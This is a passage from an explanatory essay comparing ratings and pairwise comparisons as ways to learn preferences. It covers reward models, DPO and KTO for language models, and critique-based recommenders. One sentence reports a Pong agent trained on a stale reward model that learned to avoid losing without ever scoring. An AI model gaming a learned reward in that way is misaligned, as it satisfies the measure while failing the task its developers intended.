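comparing: between 0.0008κ × dσo² / n and (5/κ²) × dσo² / n

Here κ depends on how far apart the utilities can be relative to the noise, and it is never more than ¼. Since d/n appears in every expression, it cancels. Once n is large enough, the better form depends on the noise, not on how many items or answers there are. Comparing certainly wins if

σc² > (5/κ²) × σo²

and scoring certainly wins if σc² < 0.0008κ × σo².

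Even with κ at its maximum, the first condition requires the variance for scores to be more than 80 times the variance for comparisons. The second requires it to be less than one five-thousandth of the variance for comparisons. Most real tasks probably fall in the wide gap between the two, where the theorem doesn't establish which form is better. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) states the condition in the same general form. Shah and colleagues advise collecting a few answers of each kind where the truth is known, and measuring the noise.

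They also estimated the true values in three of their tasks from the answers of five workers at a time. Comparing gave clearly smaller errors than scoring for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and somewhat smaller ones for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes, where the two forms had been about equally noisy, scoring gave slightly smaller errors (0.350 against 0.358). Comparing produced the better ranking in all three tasks.

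The later paper *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) proves that a method that uses scores can beat every method that uses only each reviewer's ranking, no matter how differently the reviewers use the scale. An example with two cars shows how this is possible. User One's utilities are 6 for the new automatic SUV and 5 for the used automatic compact. On strict days she takes 3 points off every rating, and on lenient days she adds 2. She rates one car on a strict day and the other on a lenient day, and the assistant doesn't know which car she rated on which day.

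| | Rating of the SUV | Rating of the compact | Higher rating goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUV on the lenient day | 8 | 2 | the better car, by 6 points |
| SUV on the strict day | 3 | 7 | the worse car, by 4 points |

If the two cases are equally likely, always picking the car with the higher rating is right half the time. But the gap between the ratings is larger when they are right, so the assistant can do better by picking the higher-rated car with a probability of 50% plus 5% for each point of the gap. It is then right 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, or 55% overall. This gain is small, and it depends on the days being random. If she always looked at SUVs when she was in a bad mood, the ratings would mislead the assistant.

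### Using both

Recent work has moved towards asking users for both ratings and comparisons. Fageot and colleagues note that most published studies favour comparisons, but that ratings are far more abundant, so discarding them wastes data. Like the earlier formula for "good", their model treats a rating as a comparison with a threshold. On simulated data, combining ratings and comparisons beat using either alone for the same budget when the order of the top items mattered most and the system chose its comparisons among them.

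*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) explains why a mixture of ratings and comparisons suits this purpose. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings take little effort, and comparisons are much better for ordering the top options once the system has identified them. Eight such ratings would pick out User One's four good cars, and at most five comparisons would then put those four in order. Ordering all eight cars by comparisons alone could take sixteen. These counts assume that she makes no mistakes and her standard stays at 4.5.

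Comparisons seem to help most where the criterion is vague. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts scored paintings and also compared them in pairs. They agreed with each other more when comparing than when scoring in at least 14 of the 15 combinations of painting category and criterion. The gain was largest for overall quality, the criterion most open to interpretation. Agreement among experts is useful for a shared standard, but it doesn't show that comparisons match each expert's own taste better than scores do.

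### Which answer to believe

When a person's rating and comparison conflict, Hsee and colleagues think the comparison is usually the better guide. Their best evidence comes from cases where one option is plainly superior. Hsee (1998) found that people shown only 7 ounces of ice cream overflowing a small cup would pay more than people shown only 8 ounces in a partly empty large cup. People shown both would pay more for the 8 ounces. Those who saw only one serving presumably also preferred more ice cream to less, so the comparison seems to reflect what they wanted better than the separate prices do.

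But Hsee and colleagues also give a reason to trust separate judgments. In their thought experiment, a buyer in a shop can hear that an ugly pair of loudspeakers sounds slightly better than a handsome pair, so she buys the ugly one. At home she has nothing to compare the sound with, and she sees the ugly speakers every day. Her separate ratings of the two pairs might have predicted her satisfaction better than her comparison did. The same could easily happen with a car that is slightly quieter than its rival on a test drive.

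Comparisons and ratings may also draw on different motives. In a 1992 study by Max Bazerman and colleagues, people considered ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. When they compared two settlements, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Hsee and colleagues say that $600 is hard to judge alone, whereas an unequal split is easy to recognise. Bazerman and colleagues later suggested that people feel they *should* take the larger sum but *want* to be treated equally, and that judging options separately leaves them freer to follow what they want. If they are right, an assistant that relies on comparisons would learn what its user thinks she ought to choose.

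People may construct a preference while they answer, as the psychologists whom Patel cites believe, whereas these arguments all assume that the preference already exists. Hoeffler and Ariely describe a father-to-be shopping for his first pushchair. He notices that some are heavy and others light, and he could decide that heavy ones are stable or that light ones are easy to steer. Before he thinks about it, he may not yet have a preference, and a question that draws his attention to steering could lead him to prefer a light one. Lichtenstein and Slovic also warn against inferring a person's utilities from either bids or choices, because the results will probably change with the type of question.

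But people can't always be constructing their preferences from scratch, or their ratings and comparisons of films would not agree 92.5% of the time. Construction seems most likely when products are unfamiliar or decisions are close, which is also when a buyer most needs an assistant's help.

One response is to show people the conflict and let them reconsider. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this with 11 of the 14 students who had played for money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three more did so after the interviewer showed them how she could exploit their answers, and two refused to change. The interviewer became steadily more insistent, so some of those who changed may have been yielding to her rather than discovering what they preferred.

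Lichtenstein and Slovic also released a transcript of one interview. The student had priced the riskier bet at 550 points and the safer one at 400, but he always chose the safer one. The interviewer had him imagine buying the riskier bet for 550, swapping it for the safer one and selling that for 401, which left him with neither bet and 149 points poorer. He saw the problem at once and agreed that he might change something. But he didn't want to lower his price "just to make myself look rational". He insisted that he would be happier playing the safer bet, and the interview ended with the conflict unresolved.

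Whether reconsidering helps probably depends on what caused the conflict. The student already knew everything about both bets, so the interviewer could offer only arguments. User One lacks a fact, since she couldn't judge a car's length from a figure in millimetres. If the assistant tells her how long compacts and SUVs usually are and asks her to rate the two cars again, she should give the compact 5 and the SUV 4, which would agree with her comparison.

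## Training language models on comparisons, ratings and written principles

A company that trains a language model collects judgments from many people, often about prompts (requests to the model) that somebody else wrote. It usually can't ask a person whose answers conflict to reconsider them. It fits one utility function to all the judgments. Engineers call this function a reward model because it supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher number.

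### From "response A is better" to a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train programs on tasks for which nobody could write down a reward. People watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a computer game. They could prefer one clip, call the clips equally good or say they couldn't compare them. A neural network learned to assign rewards from these judgments using the Bradley–Terry formula, under which people are more likely to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Meanwhile, the program practised using the network's current rewards, and its new attempts supplied more clips to compare.

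With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. It also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. When the network learned only from comparisons made at the start, without fresh clips, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies continued indefinitely.

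Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula to allow for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the answer. Under the original formula, User One would choose her favourite car (9) over her least favourite (0) 99.99% of the time. With the adjustment, the figure is 95%, so a single careless answer distorts the estimates less.

They chose comparisons mainly because they found that people could compare clips more consistently than score them. They also tested whether comparisons are easier to learn from. On the robotics tasks, a network that predicted comparisons did much better than one that predicted scores, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. On the Atari games, neither network was consistently better. The answers in this test came from a program with access to the true rewards, so it did not measure how well people score clips.

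OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote sample responses and ranked responses from the model. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. Eight responses give 28 pairs, as the eight cars do. Because each response appears in seven of those pairs, the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt at once instead. Finally, they trained the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for diverging too far from its behaviour before this step.

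Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the rewards, so the researchers set it at the average reward of the contractors' own sample responses. Contractors also compare only responses to the same prompt, so the data don't show how responses to different prompts compare, just as comparing compacts only with compacts and SUVs only with SUVs doesn't show how a compact compares with an SUV. A reward model that fits the data perfectly may therefore have no basis for rating a poem as good and a medical answer as poor.

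The contractors also judged responses individually, rating overall quality from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response made something up. The researchers used these judgments to evaluate the finished models and trained the reward model only on the rankings. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so even a very good reward model's rankings will often differ from any one contractor's.

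Developers commonly report how often a model ranks pairs of responses in the same order as people do. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, calculates that 738 independent pairs are enough to estimate this rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Li also points out that the rate doesn't measure how strongly the model favours one response, so a near tie counts the same as a large gap.

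### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

Most people who use a chatbot see one response at a time, and a thumbs up or down is all they can easily give. The most popular training methods could not use such labels directly, because they needed pairs. One of these methods, direct preference optimization (DPO), dispenses with a separate reward model. It treats the change in the language model itself as the reward:

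r = ln(probability of the response now ÷ its probability before training)

If training has doubled the probability of a response, r is 0.69. DPO puts r into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the model until preferred responses have a higher r than rejected ones.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, adapted this reward to monadic labels. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who held that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and feel losses more keenly. KTO tries to maximize

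λ_D × σ(β(r − z)) for a response labelled desirable

λ_U × σ(β(z − r)) for a response labelled undesirable

where z is the reference point, β controls how quickly the curve flattens, and the two λs set the weight of each kind of label. The formula closely resembles the earlier one for "this car is good", with z in place of the buyer's standard.

However, z measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, averaged over its own responses, and does not come from the person who gave the label. Suppose β and the weights are 1, z starts at 0, and training raises r for a liked response from 1 to 2. The value starts at σ(1) = 0.73 and rises to σ(2) = 0.88 if z stays at 0. If the model has become more extreme about everything, z might also rise to 1, and the value then stays at 0.73. The model therefore gains only by making the liked response more likely without drifting in general.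 This works well for limiting drift during training, but it does not distinguish a strict user from a lenient one, or "good" from "good for a used car".

To compare KTO with DPO on the same data, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair into two labels, assuming that the winner is desirable and the loser undesirable. They call this assumption naive, and it fails for User One. Her 28 pairs of cars become 56 labels, 12 of which contradict her own standard. In six pairs she considers both cars good, so the loser is wrongly marked undesirable. In another six she considers neither good, so the winner is wrongly marked desirable.

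KTO still matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40% after DPO. With KTO, it still scored 50% when the researchers kept only one response per prompt, which left no pairs. Removing the reference point lowered the score from 53.5% to 49.5%. Loss aversion probably contributed little to these results, since the default setting gives both kinds of label the same weight.

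Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO handles noisy data better. A response whose r is far from z hardly affects training, so KTO tends to ignore labels that are very hard to fit. Many of those labels will be mistakes, but some may be the unusual cases that are most important for the model to learn.

Other researchers have found KTO well behind DPO. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, by several methods and had another model compare its answers with GPT-4-Turbo's. Llama won 24% of these comparisons before training, 30% after KTO and 40% after DPO. The preference data came from a reward model rather than from people. This may explain KTO's weaker result, because such data may contain fewer of the contradictions that KTO handles well, but Tang and Feng did not test that explanation. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves conclude that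 no method of this kind is best everywhere. KTO's main attraction is that its labels are cheap and plentiful. Later work has applied it to other kinds of model, including diffusion language models (*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, 2025).

### Rating and ranking the same responses

If people's ratings and comparisons of responses agreed as well as Jones and colleagues' participants did about films, a developer could collect whichever was cheaper. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. People and GPT-3.5 rated each response from 1 to 7, and separately chose the better of two or called them equal. The researchers turned the ratings into comparisons and checked them against the direct ones:

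| | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Both forms prefer the same response | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both forms give a tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| One form gives a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The forms prefer opposite responses | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and comparisons agreed only about 41% of the time for people and 42% for GPT-3.5. If the two were unrelated, and each answer were as common as it was in the study, they would still agree about 33% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5. Most of the disagreements involve a tie, which is not surprising when about 80% of the responses scored above 4 on a seven-point scale. But even when neither the ratings nor the comparison produced a tie, people's answers matched in only about two cases out of three.

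Some of the human disagreement may come from differences between annotators rather than between forms of feedback. Bansal and colleagues describe a response that one group of annotators preferred because it was dense with information, while the annotators who rated it marked it down for the same reason. When the answers for a pair were inconsistent, the two responses also tended to be close in quality.

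The form of the question affected the trained models as well. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. They measured how often the pick beat an answer from an older OpenAI model. When people judged by comparing, the win rate was 34% without a reward model, 39% with the ratings model and 45% with the comparisons model. When people judged by rating, the ratings model raised the win rate slightly more than the comparisons model did (5 points against 4.3), though the difference could easily be chance. A developer who trains and tests with comparisons may therefore overestimate their advantage over ratings.

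Language models acting as judges are also easier to mislead when they compare responses than when they score each one alone. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi and colleagues gave worse responses superficial features that such judges tend to favour. The judges changed their verdict in about 35% of cases when comparing two responses and in 9% when scoring them separately. Putting two responses side by side makes every difference between them stand out, including those that should not matter. The same effect helped Hsee's students notice the number of entries in a dictionary.

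*Same Words, Different Judgments* collected both ratings and comparisons from the same people in the same sitting. Participants read or listened to two responses, rated each on a slider from 1 to 100, and then voted for one or declared a tie. The final analysis covered 94 people and 100 prompts, with the same wording in text and in speech. When participants voted for a winner, the median gap between their two ratings was 34 points for readers but only 20 for listeners. If a developer converted ratings to votes and counted any gap under 30 points as a tie, a typical listener's preference would be recorded as a tie, while a typical reader's would still count as a preference.

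Readers and listeners also disagreed about which response was better. Their average ratings picked the same winner for only 53 of the 100 prompts, hardly more than chance. The winner changed far more often for prompts that made sense only with the previous turn of the conversation (68%) than for prompts that stood alone (35%). Part of the disagreement must be noise, since one person's rating poorly predicted another's and the study needed about nine raters per response for good reliability in speech. Still, developers often convert text to speech and assume that preferences about the text still apply, and this result is a reason to test that assumption.

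### Rankings of more than two

A person who ranks several responses gives more information than one who picks from a pair. If User One names her two favourites among the eight cars, in order, she settles 13 of the 28 pairs. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to such rankings by treating them as a series of choices, in which she picks the best car, then the best of the rest, and so on. For her top three cars, with utilities of 9, 7 and 6, the probability that she ranks them correctly is

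e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁷ + e⁶) × e⁷/(e⁷ + e⁶) = 0.84 × 0.73 = 0.62.

If we split the ranking into three pairs and multiply their probabilities, as though she had made three separate choices, we get 0.61. The two methods differ more when the cars are close in quality. For three equally good cars, Plackett–Luce gives each order a probability of 1/6, but multiplying the pairs gives 1/8, because separate choices can also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

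Tang and Feng compared several kinds of feedback on five responses per prompt. Some of their methods used the Bradley–Terry formula, and others used a formula in which the better of two responses wins with the same probability however much better it is. The middle column adjusts for judges' tendency to favour long answers.

| Feedback and formula | Wins against GPT-4-Turbo | The same, adjusted for length | Wins on a harder test |
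|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.4% | 24.8% | 23.6% |
| Pairs, Bradley–Terry (DPO) | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| Top two, split into pairs, Bradley–Terry | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| Pairs, order only | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Single best, order only | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| Top two, order only | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

Tang and Feng conclude that richer feedback helps, but the change of formula seems to have mattered more. With ordinary pairs, the new formula raised the win rate by more than 8 points, and going from pairs to the top two added about 4. After adjustment for length, the top two beat plain DPO by less than a point. Ranking the top four of five responses gave slightly worse results than ranking the top two. Tang and Feng suggest this is because the lower places are harder to rank reliably.

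Splitting rankings into pairs did badly in that study but well in another. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that accepts images, rank three to five pictures of a simulated robot arm by how close the arm was to finishing its task. Their best Plackett–Luce setting reached a mean success rate of 86%, and in each of three tasks at least one ranking length did about as well as the alternatives or better. But in two of the tasks the best method was either Plackett–Luce or the same rankings split into pairs, so the advantage may come from asking the model to rank several items at once rather than from the Plackett–Luce formula.

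### Ties and "both are bad"

On public "arena" websites, visitors type a prompt, see responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They can usually also vote for a tie or say that both responses are bad. A "both are bad" vote is partly monadic, since it places each response below the voter's standard. It does not show which response is better.

If User One voted on pairs of cars and chose "both are bad" whenever neither car reached 4.5, she would choose it for six pairs. An arena that records these votes as ties would treat the new manual SUV (4) as equal to the used manual SUV (0), although she prefers the new one. But these votes would also show roughly where her standard lies, which votes for a winner cannot. An arena could collect information about both preferences and standards by asking users which response is better and then whether that response is good enough.

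Most rating systems count a tie as half a win for each side, which pulls the two models' scores together. Raphael Tang and colleagues questioned this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025). Across three arenas and four rating systems, they found that ignoring ties when updating the scores made predictions of later votes 1% to 3% more accurate in relative terms, even though those votes included ties. Ties were also more common for prompts that were very easy or had objective answers, so a tie is often better evidence about the prompt than about the models. For example, two models that both give the capital of France correctly will tie however much they differ in ability.

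Researchers who train reward models treat ties differently. Christiano and colleagues counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and discarded "unable to compare". Bansal and colleagues discarded ties when they trained on comparisons. So a person's judgment that two responses can't be compared may have no effect on the reward model.

### Votes from people who want different things

Votes from many people raise a further problem, because a vote doesn't record how much the voter cares. Suppose three buyers like User One prefer the used automatic compact to the used automatic SUV by 3 points each, and four like User Two prefer the SUV by 2. If the points mean the same for everyone, the compact has the higher total, 9 points to 8. But by the Bradley–Terry formula the buyers will choose the SUV about 52% of the time, so a reward model trained on the pooled votes will score the SUV higher.

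In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove that response times can supply the missing information. They use a standard psychological model in which a person gathers evidence for each option until it reaches a threshold, so a stronger preference produces a faster answer. They can estimate the average strength of preference from the choices and response times together, even if each person is anonymous and answers only once.

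The method worked on artificial data and on an experiment in which people chose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. It may be harder to apply to chatbots, because people can be slow to choose simply because the responses are long. The proof also assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a cautious person with strong views would look like one who hardly cares.

### Principles and checklists

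Developers can also give a model general written principles. These may be comparative ("choose the more honest response") or classificatory ("the response should be honest"), and training has used both kinds.

Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses comparative principles for reinforcement learning. In the first stage, the language model criticises and rewrites its own responses using written principles. In the second, a model uses a principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response, to choose between two responses. A reward model then learns from these choices as it would from people's. The principle doesn't need to set a standard for "harmless", because the model only has to decide which response is less harmful. However, the model must choose one even if both are dangerous.

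Bai and colleagues drew a principle at random for each comparison. Suppose an assistant has three principles from User One: choose the compact, choose the newer car, and choose the automatic. It has to compare the new manual SUV (4) with the used manual compact (3). It picks the compact if it draws the principle about size and the SUV if it draws the one about age. The principle about gearboxes doesn't help because both cars are manual. The votes split evenly, although she prefers the SUV. How often the assistant draws each principle has replaced her own weights without anyone consulting her.

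Rubrics and checklists use classificatory principles. The developer, or another language model, writes a list of things a good response should do, and a judge checks the response against each one. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan and colleagues generated a separate checklist for every instruction. Of the methods they compared, only theirs improved a model on all five benchmarks. Each checklist item applies to a single response, but the researchers used the total scores to pair better responses with worse ones, then trained the model on those pairs by DPO.

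Judges have less room to disagree over a checklist question such as "Does the response mention the side effects?" than over a general thumbs up, because two judges who call a response "good" may have different criteria in mind. The checklist also shows the developer why a response scored badly. However, it gives credit only for what its author thought of, so a checklist for cameras would probably have missed the problem with Hansson's leaking camera.

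### When good qualities conflict

A list of good qualities doesn't settle what to do when no response has them all. User One's list is "compact, new, automatic". An assistant that counts how many of these features each car has can rank 22 of the 28 pairs of cars. The other six pairs are ties, either between cars with two features or between cars with one, and in each of them User One has to give up one feature for another. McGeachie and Doyle's minimizing function produces the same ties.

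Giving each item points equal to her weight for that feature solves the problem for her, because the checklist then becomes her additive utility function. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests medical answers this way. Doctors wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. But somebody has to choose the points, and people find such numbers hard to supply. User Two's checklist would also need an item for the combination of size and age.

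*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, describes a conflict of this kind, which arose when users asked for something harmful. The contractors put helpfulness first when they ranked responses for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers said the evaluation reflected what they really cared about, and left the harder design decisions to later work. Even if everyone involved had agreed that responses should be helpful, truthful and harmless, the two sets of instructions would still have produced different rankings.

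Developers publish long specifications of how their models should behave, but these do not always settle conflicts between values. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang and colleagues generated scenarios that force a choice between two legitimate values and gave them to twelve leading models. The models' behaviour diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios. Some of this divergence may reflect different trade-offs that companies want, but the researchers also found principles that contradicted each other or were open to several interpretations. In those cases, a model has to get its priorities from something other than the specification.

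A developer can write a rule for each conflict it foresees, just as User Two can state an exception for used cars, but the number of possible conflicts grows quickly. Ten qualities make 45 pairs, and the right trade-off within a pair may depend on how much of each quality is at stake. Comparisons between complete responses are useful because the person comparing them has to make the trade-off, even if she can't explain it. Written principles and comparisons may therefore work best together, with the developer specifying in the principles which qualities matter and using the comparisons to estimate how much.

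### Values that may not fit on one scale

All of these methods end with a number for each response, so one response must be better than, worse than or equal to another. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that values may be incommensurable, with no common scale on which to weigh them. Someone choosing between a kind response and a frank one may find neither better, yet not find them equal. They also identify three assumptions behind current practice: that preferences represent human values adequately, that rational people maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, and that AI systems should therefore match the preferences of one or more people.

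They also argue that a preference records too little about a person's values. One annotator may choose a response because it is kind, and another may choose it because it is accurate. The data will contain two identical votes, so a reward model trained on them can't reliably predict how either person would judge a response that is kind but inaccurate. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats the criticism and adds that current methods treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging.

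Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. The question then changes from "which response do people prefer?" to "is this good as the work of an assistant?", which in Geach and Hansson's terms is a monadic question with a stated category. Under such standards, a system can refuse a request that its user would prefer it to grant.

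*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) accepts that incommensurability is a problem. It argues that people's choices can't reveal incommensurability, because someone who picks A over B may think A is better or may have had to pick between two options she couldn't compare. But it doubts that role-based standards avoid the problem, since the standards for a role, such as the kindness and frankness expected of a good assistant, can be incommensurable too. It also expects developers to keep using preferences, partly because behavioural data are so abundant.

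Some philosophers deny that such gaps exist. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, defend a principle about every comparative expression in ordinary language, including "better". Where F is an adjective,

if x and y are each at least as F as themselves, then x is at least as F as y, or y is at least as F as x.

The condition at the start only excludes things to which the adjective doesn't apply. A song isn't as hairy as anything, even itself, so the principle doesn't require it to be more or less hairy than another song. But if "good" applies to two responses, one must be better or they must be equally good.

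Dorr and colleagues argue that certain inferences which seem obviously valid depend on this principle. One is the step from "A is good and B is not" to "A is better than B", which Chisholm and Sosa derived from their own definitions. Dorr and colleagues take for granted what Hansson calls positivity, but that implies only that B is not at least as good as A. The principle is needed to rule out that A and B are incomparable. Learning from labels relies on this inference, for example when a model is trained to favour responses with a thumbs up over those with a thumbs down.

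The defence also explains why people often feel that two things can't be compared. "Good" depends on context, and the principle applies only if the word keeps the same meaning throughout. It sounds absurd to say that a cup of coffee must be better than, worse than or as good as the latest *Star Wars* film. Dorr and colleagues reply that there may be no single sense of "good" that covers both, or that it is very hard to find one. They could likewise say that the kind response and the frank one may each be better in a different sense, and that the annotator hesitates because nobody has told her which sense to use.

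If they are right, it is not a logical mistake for a reward model to give every response a number. But the argument concerns what "better" means, and an annotator may still not know which response is better, or may have no settled preference between them. Developers would also have to decide which sense of "better" the numbers express. An annotator who answers "unable to compare" may mean that the instructions didn't specify a sense, so discarding her answer loses useful evidence whichever side is right about incomparability.

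## Assistants and robots that are told preferences in sentences

A chatbot's reward model pools the judgments of many people, mostly votes or scores. An assistant that serves one person can also learn from what she says. If she rejects an SUV because "it won't fit in my garage", the assistant learns which feature she objected to, which it would have to guess if she had only clicked on another car.

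### What people say when someone asks

In *Coached Conversational Preference Elicitation*, Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2019) studied how people describe their taste in films when nobody suggests the vocabulary. Paid participants talked to what sounded like a digital assistant, but a person was typing its replies and a speech program read them aloud. This person asked what kinds of films the participant liked, then asked for a film they liked, a film they disliked and the reasons. The person was told not to bring up particular actors, directors or genres.

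The researchers labelled the preferences in 502 conversations, which typically lasted under four minutes. On average, a conversation contained 12.5 preferences about particular films, 5.5 about genres and 0.3 about people such as actors. Preferences about particular films were thus about twice as common as the more general ones, even though the script aimed to get people talking about kinds of film. The two can be hard to tell apart. One participant said of *The Exorcist*, "I don't like how anxious it makes me", which is about one film but suggests a dislike of many others.

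People seem to volunteer comparisons rarely, though Radlinski and colleagues didn't count them. *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation* (Balog, Radlinski and Karatzoglou, 2021) cites an estimate that 10% of the sentences in typical reviews contain a comparison. Patel found a similar share among people's answers about laptops.

Comparisons also tend to come late in a conversation. Wärnestål, Degerstedt and Jönsson (2007), in *PCQL*, studied conversations in which one person recommended films to another. About half of the customers' remarks (50.7%) stated a preference, and 28.6% were factual questions. Customers typically began with monadic statements such as "I like Bruce Willis", then asked what was available, and used comparisons to refine their preferences once they had some options. This order makes sense because a customer can say what she likes without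 knowing what is in stock, but it means the recommender has to start with statements whose standard and comparison class are unclear.

Nunes, Barbosa and Lucena (2010), in *Understanding How Users Express Preferences*, asked 192 people to write down what someone buying a laptop for them would need to know. Each participant then chose up to five laptops from a catalogue of 144, and an expert who had read only the instructions recommended up to five. The two lists shared at least one laptop in 29% of the 183 usable cases. Two random lists of five would overlap about 16% of the time, so the instructions helped only a little.

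The test was strict because the expert could recommend a nearly identical laptop and still miss. But the participants had also left things out of their instructions. After seeing the catalogue, 32% of them revised what they had written, and half of the changes added a feature they hadn't mentioned. Novices described what they would use the laptop for, while participants who knew more about laptops listed processors and memory. This knowledge made no statistically significant difference to how often the expert's picks matched the participants' own.

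### "Like this, but cheaper"

If people notice what they want only when they see the options, an assistant can show one early and let the user say what is wrong with it. Researchers call a remark such as "like this, but cheaper" a critique. It compares the item shown with another that the user describes only by how it differs. When User One looks at the new manual SUV (4) and says "like this, but smaller", the natural interpretation is that she would prefer the new manual compact (7). "Like this" means that everything else should stay the same, so a critique is less ambiguous than "I prefer compacts to SUVs".

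But a user can only criticise what she notices. *Preference-based Search Using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* describes a search tool that also shows options the user would like if she had a preference she hasn't mentioned. If User One has said nothing about gearboxes, the tool might show an automatic next to the manual, which could prompt her to say that she prefers the automatic.

A catalogue lists each car's price and size, but no catalogue can settle which of two films is "less violent". Balog and colleagues call violence a soft attribute. One item can have more of it than another, but how much an item has is not a fact that everyone can verify and agree on. To find out how far people agree, they had online workers sort films they had seen into three groups: those with less of an attribute than a given film, those with about the same and those with more. They then scored each attribute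 by how well different people's answers agreed:

| Attribute | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Scary | 0.962 |
| Violent | 0.946 |
| Romantic | 0.885 |
| Original | 0.808 |
| Boring | 0.791 |
| Overrated | 0.766 |

These scores make agreement look higher than it is. In the formula that Balog and colleagues use, two people who give opposite answers about a pair of films still score 0.5, so people who answered at random would average about 0.75. People nearly share a ranking of films by how scary they are, but hardly agree on how overrated they are. An assistant can use everyone's judgments to find a less scary film, but to find a less boring one it has to know what the user finds boring.

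To act on "less violent", an assistant can rank films by violence, find the current one and move down the ranking. Yes-or-no tags work poorly for this because all the films tagged "violent" tie. The assistant also has to decide how far to move. Balog and colleagues point out that someone who has just seen a very violent film and asks for a less violent one probably doesn't want a film with no violence. On average, the workers put about a third of the films in the "about the same" group, which gives designers some idea of how big a step must be for users to notice it.

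Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, distinguish two ways people can differ over a word. They may differ in degree, when they rank films by violence in the same order but start calling them "violent" at different points. Or they may differ in sense, as when one person uses "funny" for slapstick and another for odd characters. Differences in sense affect both classificatory and comparative remarks, while differences in degree affect only classificatory ones such as "that was violent", because "less violent" doesn't depend on where a person starts calling films violent.

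Göpfert and colleagues start with an ordinary recommender system, which learns from ratings to represent each film as a point in a space with many dimensions. They then use a small number of films that users have tagged to find a direction in that space along which films become more violent, or funnier. If users mean different things by a tag, the method can find a separate direction for each meaning and work out which one a given user has in mind. If it finds no direction, the attribute probably has little to do with what people like, since the system could predict their ratings without it. They report that these directions improved recommendations when users made critiques.

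### Praise, descriptions and corrections

A critique names the feature the user wants to change, but people also give feedback that names no feature at all. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, let people teach in whatever words they liked. In their online game, one player steered a robot that collected coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each. Only the other player, the teacher, could see the values, and after each round the teacher sent the first player messages. The 104 pairs of players used three forms of feedback, sometimes more than one in a round:

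| Form | Example | Kind of statement in the example | Share of rounds | Score of a program taught only in this form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | specific, monadic | 63% | 50.4% |
| Descriptive | "The light-blue squares are high valued" | generalising, monadic | 34% | 58.2% |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | specific, dyadic | 6% | 31.7% |

The scores in the last column are percentages of the highest possible score. Teachers mostly described the shapes at first and switched to praise once the learner was doing well. Comparisons may have been rare partly because, in this game, it was easier to say which shapes were valuable than to spell out a better route.

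To learn from all three forms, Sumers and colleagues wrote a program that splits each message into a sentiment (how positive it is) and the features it is about. It then looks for feature weights that explain the sentiments:

sentiment = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + noise

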